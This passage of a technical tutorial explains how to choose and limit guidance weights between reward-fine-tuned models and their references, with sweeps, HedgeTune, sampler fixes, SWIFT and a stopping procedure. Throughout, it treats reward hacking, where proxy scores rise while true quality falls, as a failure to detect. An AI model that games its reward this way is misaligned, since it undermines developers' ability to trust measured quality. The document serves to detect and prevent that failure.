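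In theory, a developer can use outputs at w = 1 to predict whether a slightly larger weight will improve quality. The developer draws several outputs for each prompt from the fine-tuned model, computes their log ratios and has independent judges rate them. A slightly larger weight should improve quality if the covariance between ratings and log ratios is positive, and reduce it if the covariance is negative. The developer has to compare outputs for the same prompt, since implicit rewards for different prompts have different constants. The covariance also gives only the slope at w = 1. In the three-output example, the covariance at w = 1 is clearly positive, but quality is lower at w = 4 than at w = 1.

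The judges' errors also need to be independent of the training reward's errors. If the training reward and the judge both favour long answers, both scores will rise as the weight increases, and reward hacking will look like the correction of an excessive penalty.

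## Choosing and limiting the weight

Developers can use theory to understand what a guidance weight does, but they have to find the best weight by experiment, because it depends on how well they guessed β and on where the proxy reward goes wrong. They can also change the sampler so that a high weight does less damage, or get a similar effect without running a second model.

### Sweeping the weight

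The basic method is a sweep, in which the developer samples at several weights on held-out prompts (those not used in training) and scores the outputs. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* chose α using a separate reward model that had not been used to label preferences for the twelve public models or to train them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the search needed only one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

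The training reward can't be used to choose w because, in theory, its average never falls as w rises. A sweep scored by this reward would select the largest weight tested unless the sampler broke down first. For the text-rendering model, OCR accuracy was highest at w = 2.8, the largest weight Jin and colleagues tested, while the aesthetic score was highest at w = 0.

A developer can combine the two by deciding in advance how much fidelity to give up. If the aesthetic score may fall at most 0.1 below the fine-tuned model's 5.20, the largest acceptable weight in the sweep is 1.6, with a text accuracy of 0.910. If the score has to stay within 0.15 of the original model's 5.40, the largest acceptable weight is 0.6, with an accuracy of 0.838, which keeps 86 per cent of the gain from training. Because a limit like this can require a weight below one, a sweep should include such weights.

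The fidelity measure needs prompts unlike the training prompts. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text and scored it on DrawBench, a set of general prompts. With one faulty update rule, text accuracy rose quickly for the first 100 training steps, while ImageReward and PickScore on the general prompts fell from the start. Text accuracy later collapsed to 0.34. This happened during training, not in a sweep of w, but someone watching only text accuracy would have seen nothing wrong until late.

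Chance can also distort the results of a sweep. If each sign were scored as right or wrong and 92 per cent were right, two separate sets of 1,000 images would typically differ by about 1.2 points by chance, which is more than the 0.9 points the text model gained between w = 2.2 and w = 2.8. Using the same prompts and random seeds at every weight reduces this noise. Luck also tends to inflate the best score in a sweep, so the chosen weight needs checking on fresh prompts.

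### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues automated the search for the point where true quality stops improving. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, sets the number of samples in best-of-n or the corresponding settings of their two variants of it. It doesn't set a guidance weight, but its logic carries over in part. It works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers and give each one two scores, the proxy reward and a measure of true quality.
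2. Rank the answers by proxy reward and replace each reward with its percentile u, from 0 to 1.
3. Write down how the selection method favours each percentile. Best-of-n gives percentile u a density of p(u) = n uⁿ⁻¹, since the best of many samples usually has a high percentile.
4. Compute the slope of expected true quality as n changes. This is the average, under that density, of true quality times 1/n + ln u, which is the rate at which log p(u) changes with n.
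5. Find the n at which the slope is zero and round it to a whole number.

Suppose true quality is u − 0.5u²⁰, where u is a sample's percentile on the proxy, written as a fraction. Quality rises with u up to about the 89th percentile, then falls to 0.5 at the top. If we draw n samples and keep the one with the highest proxy score, its expected quality peaks at n = 7.8, so HedgeTune would choose 8 samples. Expected quality is 0.48 for a single sample, 0.75 for the best of 8 and 0.62 for the best of 50.

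The algorithm needs only the paired scores, not the language model, but the true-quality scores are hard to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, or a reward model that is too slow for everyday use, because the scoring is needed only once, for calibration. In their experiment, a gold reward model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about ten million answers, which is too many for people to rate. When such scores aren't available, they recommend an ordinary search over settings.

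If the proxy disagrees with true quality from the start, the best setting for the softer selection rule is zero, which returns the reference model and is equivalent to w = 0 in guidance. The slope can also be zero at a minimum, so a developer should check that quality is lower on both sides.

To adapt this to guidance, a developer could use the fact that the tilted distribution at weight w is a reweighted version of the fine-tuned model:

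$$\pi_w(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)\,e^{(w-1)\,\ell(x)}, \qquad \ell(x)=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

The developer can use the same ratings and log ratios that gave the slope of quality at w = 1 to predict average quality at another weight without sampling there. The prediction is an average of the ratings in which each answer counts in proportion to exp((w − 1)ℓ). With enough samples from the three-output example, this method would recover the peak at w = 1.79.

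The prediction quickly becomes unreliable as w rises, though, because a few answers with extreme log ratios get all the weight. In the earlier example of a fine-tuned model 5 nats from its reference, with a bell-shaped implicit reward, reweighting a thousand answers leaves an effective sample of about 670 at w = 1.2, 82 at w = 1.5, and less than one at w = 2. The method also ignores sampler errors, and it is impractical for image models because an image's exact probability is too hard to compute. For weights more than slightly above one, the developer has to generate the guided outputs and look at them.

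### Guiding only at some noise levels

The sampler causes some of the damage at high weights, and developers of prompt guidance have proposed many fixes. The simplest is to guide only at middle noise levels. At high noise, the difference between the two scores can push samples toward the edge of the target group. At very low noise, the image is nearly finished, so skipping guidance mainly saves computation.

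The Gaussian example shows how much the high noise levels matter. With w = 2, the exact variance is 1/3, but the deterministic sampler gives 1/4 when guidance is on at every step. If the sampler instead runs the fine-tuned model alone until the noise variance has fallen to 1 and then switches guidance on, the result is exactly 1/3. With w = 3, the exact variance is 0.25, and guidance at every step gives 0.125. The same cutoff gives 0.22, which is close but not exact, so no single cutoff is right for every weight.

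Hegazy, Shouraki and colleagues (2026) compared several repairs in *UniGuide*, using a small and a large diffusion model on 512 × 512 ImageNet images. The Fréchet distance in the table works like FID but uses a newer image network, and lower is better. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones.

| Method | Fréchet distance, small model | Fréchet distance, large model | Recall, small model | Recall, large model |
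|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 85.8 | 55.7 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Limited noise interval | 78.2 | 38.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| CFG++ | 93.5 | 47.3 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Learned schedule | 79.3 | 47.2 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Limiting the interval improved both measures for both models. These are preliminary workshop results, all from guidance toward a class label. They don't show how much such a fix would help with guidance between a reference model and a reward-tuned one, where the predictions differ because of the tuning.

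### Changing what the sampler adds

CFG++ changes where guidance enters a denoising step. A deterministic step estimates the finished picture from the noisy one, then puts back a smaller amount of noise. If D_w is the combined estimate at weight w, and σ and σ′ are the noise levels before and after the step, then

$$x' = D_w + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,(x - D_\lambda)$$

Ordinary guidance changes both the picture and the noise (λ = w). CFG++ leaves the noise term unguided (λ = 0), which is meant to keep samples close to realistic images. Setting λ = 0 in reward guidance would mean that the noise term comes from the reference model alone.

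CFG++ helped the large model but made the small one worse. Its weights are also on a different scale. Hegazy and colleagues show that a CFG++ step with weight w equals an ordinary step with weight wσ/(σ − σ′). A CFG++ weight of 0.6 therefore acts like an ordinary weight of 6 if the step removes a tenth of the noise, and like 1.2 if it removes half. More steps make the effective weight larger, so a developer has to repeat the sweep after changing the number of steps. CFG-Zero*, a variant for flow-matching models, rescales the unprompted velocity before the subtraction and sets the velocity to zero in the first steps.

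Sadat, Hilliges and Weber reduced oversaturation by separating the difference between the two predictions into two components. One is parallel to the stronger prediction, so adding it makes every pixel value more extreme. The other is perpendicular to it and changes the content of the picture. Their projection removes or weakens the parallel component.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, the fine-tuned model predicts (0.8, 0) for two pixels, and the reference predicts (0.6, −0.2). The difference is (0.2, 0.2), so w = 3 gives (1.2, 0.4), whose first value is out of range. Projecting out the part of the difference parallel to (0.8, 0) leaves (0, 0.2), and the result is (0.8, 0.4). In reward guidance, if the model learned stronger contrast from the reward and users like it, the projection removes some of that improvement too. Hegazy and colleagues point out that the geometric arguments behind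 such projections hold only at low noise.

### A weaker copy as the reference

Autoguidance, which Karras and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same formula, but the reference is a smaller or less trained model for the same task. Both models make similar mistakes, but the weaker model's are larger, so moving away from its prediction tends to correct the stronger one.

*SWIFT* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of autoguidance on four kinds of image model. Autoguidance lowered FID from 2.09 to 1.70, from 5.49 to 2.16, from 4.94 to 1.79 and from 20.37 to 4.02, with larger drops for models that started with a higher FID.

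Autoguidance has no proxy reward to exploit, since both models are trained on the same data. In reward guidance, the reference and fine-tuned models are trained toward different distributions, and the difference between them includes the intended change as well as any shared mistakes that training reduced. A developer who mainly wants cleaner pictures could therefore leave the reward weight at 1 and use autoguidance, which would require a weak copy of the fine-tuned model. An early checkpoint from reward training would not work, because its difference from the final model would again include the effect of the reward.

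### Learned schedules

Jin and colleagues keep w constant during sampling and leave varying it between steps to future work. Hegazy and colleagues trained a small network to choose the weights for class guidance. At each step, the network receives eight numbers, including the noise level, the size of the difference between the two predictions and the angle between them. It outputs values between 0 and 5 for w and λ.

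They trained this network by reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for how confidently a classifier recognised the requested class and one for variety among images of the same class. Users choose how much each reward counts. The learned schedules rose and fell during sampling and differed between the two image models, so a schedule that works for one model can't simply be reused for another.

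They report that the learned schedules beat every other method on the trade-off between classifier confidence and variety, but they had trained the schedules using those two measures as rewards. On recall, which was not a reward, the learned schedule scored worst of all the methods for both models, even when the two rewards counted equally. Its Fréchet distance was also worse than that of the limited interval. Adding a reward to fix guidance therefore introduced a second proxy that needs checking. They anticipated part of this problem and included an optional cap on the classifier score to prevent reward hacking.

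### Excluding implausible tokens

For text, the most useful fix is to stop the sampler from amplifying very rare tokens. Contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are more probable under a strong language model than under a weak one, does this with a plausibility limit. Before comparing the models, it discards every token whose probability under the strong model is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's. In reward guidance, the fine-tuned model would serve as the strong model.

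In the earlier rare-token example, the sensible token had a probability of 0.6 under the fine-tuned model and the rare one 0.001. With a limit of one tenth of the highest probability, only tokens above 0.06 are kept. The rare token, which had 49 per cent of the probability at w = 2 without the limit, now gets none. The sensible token gets 69 per cent and the other remaining token 31 per cent.

The limit has to use probabilities from before the extrapolation. Many systems already discard unlikely tokens just before sampling, but by then guidance has made the rare token the most likely one, so that step would keep it.

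The limit also removes rare tokens that are correct, no matter how strongly the log ratio favours them. Auditors who amplify hidden behaviours should leave the limit off, because a hostile phrase that appears once in 5,000 answers may well start with a token that it would exclude.

### What two models cost

When combined with prompt guidance, reward guidance needs four predictions at every step, so 20 steps take 80 predictions instead of 40. Using reward guidance on only 8 of the 20 steps reduces the total to 56.

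Guidance can need much less memory than two full models would take. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their image model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. A sampler can then keep one copy of the original model and run it with and without the added matrices, though it still has to make both predictions.

The more a model will be used, the more worthwhile it is to retrain it to avoid the extra computation. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, running two models added 5.6 seconds per image. If retraining took 1,000 hours on the same hardware, it would save as much time as it took after about 640,000 images. A developer who needs a few thousand pictures has no reason to retrain, but a public service could reach that number quickly.

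### Getting the effect without a second model

| Option | Models run at each step | New training | Changing the strength later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 2 | none | change w |
| ExPO | 1 | none | combine the parameters again |
| Retraining at β/w | 1 | a full run with the reward | retrain |
| Distillation | 1 | imitation of the guided sampler | retrain, unless w is an input |
| Best-of-n | 1, for each of n outputs | none | change n |

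A developer can use a sweep over w to choose β without training a model for each value. If β was 0.04 and w = 2 looks best, the developer retrains from the same reference with β = 0.02. Liu and colleagues found this substitution roughly accurate for summaries, but β/w is only a first guess. In the Gaussian example, the sampler at w = 2 produces what exact theory gives at w = 3, so a model retrained at β/2 would produce milder outputs than those the developer approved. Retraining also optimizes the reward again and may exploit new flaws in the proxy, so the new model needs the same tests as the guided one.

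Distillation trains one network to reproduce the combined output of the two models at each step. It uses no reward, so it can't introduce new ways to exploit one. The network copies the guided sampler's behavior, including its errors, so its outputs should stay close to those the developer tested.

Best-of-n sampling from the fine-tuned model needs no training and no reference model. The scorer can be a person or a more accurate measure of quality than the training reward, and every candidate is something the fine-tuned model would produce without guidance.

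Best-of-2 takes about as much computation as guidance. For a bell-shaped reward, it raises the average score by 0.56 standard deviations. With a fine-tuned model 5 nats from its reference, guidance gives the same rise in implicit reward at w = 1.18. If the best weight is about that small, best-of-2 is probably the safer choice. For larger increases, best-of-n soon needs too much computation. Best-of-50 adds only about 2.2 standard deviations, which guidance reaches at w = 1.7.

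### Training the extrapolation in

SWIFT moves autoguidance from sampling into training. A diffusion model normally learns to predict the clean image x₀ from a noisy version. He and colleagues first train a weak model, freeze it, and then train the main model toward a different target:

$$y = x_0 + \alpha\,(x_0 - D_{\mathrm{weak}})$$

where D_weak is the weak model's prediction. The target lies beyond the clean image, on the side away from the weak model's mistake. This looks like training on wrong answers, but it can compensate for a network that stops short of its target.

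Suppose the correct value of some feature is 1, the weak model predicts 0.5, and training brings the main model to 80 per cent of its target. Without extrapolation, the main model predicts 0.8. With α = 0.4, the target is 1.2 and the model predicts 0.96. With α = 1, the target is 1.5 and the model predicts 1.2, which is too high by the same amount that 0.8 was too low.

He and colleagues used α = 0.4 in most of their tests. FID without guidance fell by 16 to 49 per cent across all 18 set-ups of one benchmark. Using the weak model added about 9 per cent to the computation of the main training run, on top of the computation needed to train the weak model first. Sampling then needs only one model.

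SWIFT also lowered the best guidance weight in a model that supports internal guidance, where a prediction from the network's middle layers serves as the weak one. The best weight was 1.78 after ordinary training and 1.20 after SWIFT, and the best FID improved from 1.04 to 0.99. The numerical example shows the same pattern. With guidance away from 0.5, it takes a weight of 1.67 to raise the ordinary model's 0.8 to 1, but only 1.09 to raise the SWIFT model's 0.96 to 1.

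SWIFT used no reward, so it provides no evidence about reward hacking. It does show that a good weight is specific to one training run. A developer who improves the training and keeps the old weight will probably overshoot, because the improved training already makes part of the correction.

### Guided reference models in reinforcement learning

Training can also apply extrapolation to the reference model. Image models usually run with prompt guidance, but many reinforcement learning methods leave it out to save computation. The KL penalty then keeps the trained model close to an unguided reference, which produces weaker images. Cao and colleagues instead used a reference with prompt guidance switched on.

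With μ_γ for the reference at prompt weight γ, and μ₁ for the reference without guidance, their argument is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu_\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[r + \beta\log\frac{\mu_\gamma}{\mu_1}\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu_1)$$

A guided reference therefore acts like an extra reward for pictures that prompt guidance makes more likely. This helps when the task reward doesn't measure appearance.

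On GenEval, training without guidance reached 0.94 but lowered ImageReward on general prompts from 0.92 to 0.54. Training with a prompt weight of 4.5 reached 0.96, with ImageReward at 0.97. The result was less clear for text rendering, where accuracy rose from 0.94 to 0.97 but ImageReward was slightly lower with the guided reference, at 0.79 against 0.83.

Cao and colleagues also tried prompt weights of 1, 2, 4.5 and 6. Before any fine-tuning, a model of human preferences rated pictures made at 6 marginally above those made at 4.5 (10.04 against 9.96), so anyone who tested only the original model would have chosen 6. Early training went well at both weights, but after 150 steps training at 6 produced oversaturated images and scores dropped sharply, while training at 4.5 stayed stable.

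This warning concerns the prompt weight, not w. Training may have made the problem worse, because the model learned from its own guided images. Ordinary reward guidance doesn't train the model on its own guided outputs. But a developer who distils a guided model, guides the result and distils it again would create that loop, and should measure fidelity in every round.

### A procedure, and when to stop

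1. Check that the fine-tuned model started from the reference model, and fix the prompt weight, number of steps and other sampling settings.
2. Choose a quality measure whose errors are unlikely to match those of the training reward, a fidelity measure on general prompts and a measure of variety. Decide how far the last two may fall.
3. Sample at weights such as 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2, with the same prompts and seeds and several outputs per prompt. If the model had very little training, include larger weights.
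4. Among the weights within the limits, take the one with the highest quality. If two are nearly tied, take the one closer to 1.
5. On fresh prompts, have people compare outputs at that weight with outputs at w = 1, without telling them which is which.
6. Spend the same computation on the fine-tuned model alone, with twice as many steps or best-of-2. If that does as well, use it.
7. If guidance still wins and the model will see heavy use, retrain at β/w or distil, and repeat the tests on the new model.

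Several results should make a developer stop raising the weight:

- The training reward keeps rising while independent quality falls, which is the mark of reward hacking.
- Average quality rises, but guidance makes more individual outputs worse than before.
- Outputs for the same prompt become near copies of one another.
- Text contains stray fragments, or colours saturate. A plausibility limit or a limited noise interval may fix this, but the sweep then has to start again.

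If the best weight is below 1, fine-tuning has already changed the model too much, and the developer should use the lower weight. If the only available measure is the reward used in training, the developer should keep the weight at 1, because a higher reward in the sweep could reflect either a real improvement or an exploited flaw in the reward.
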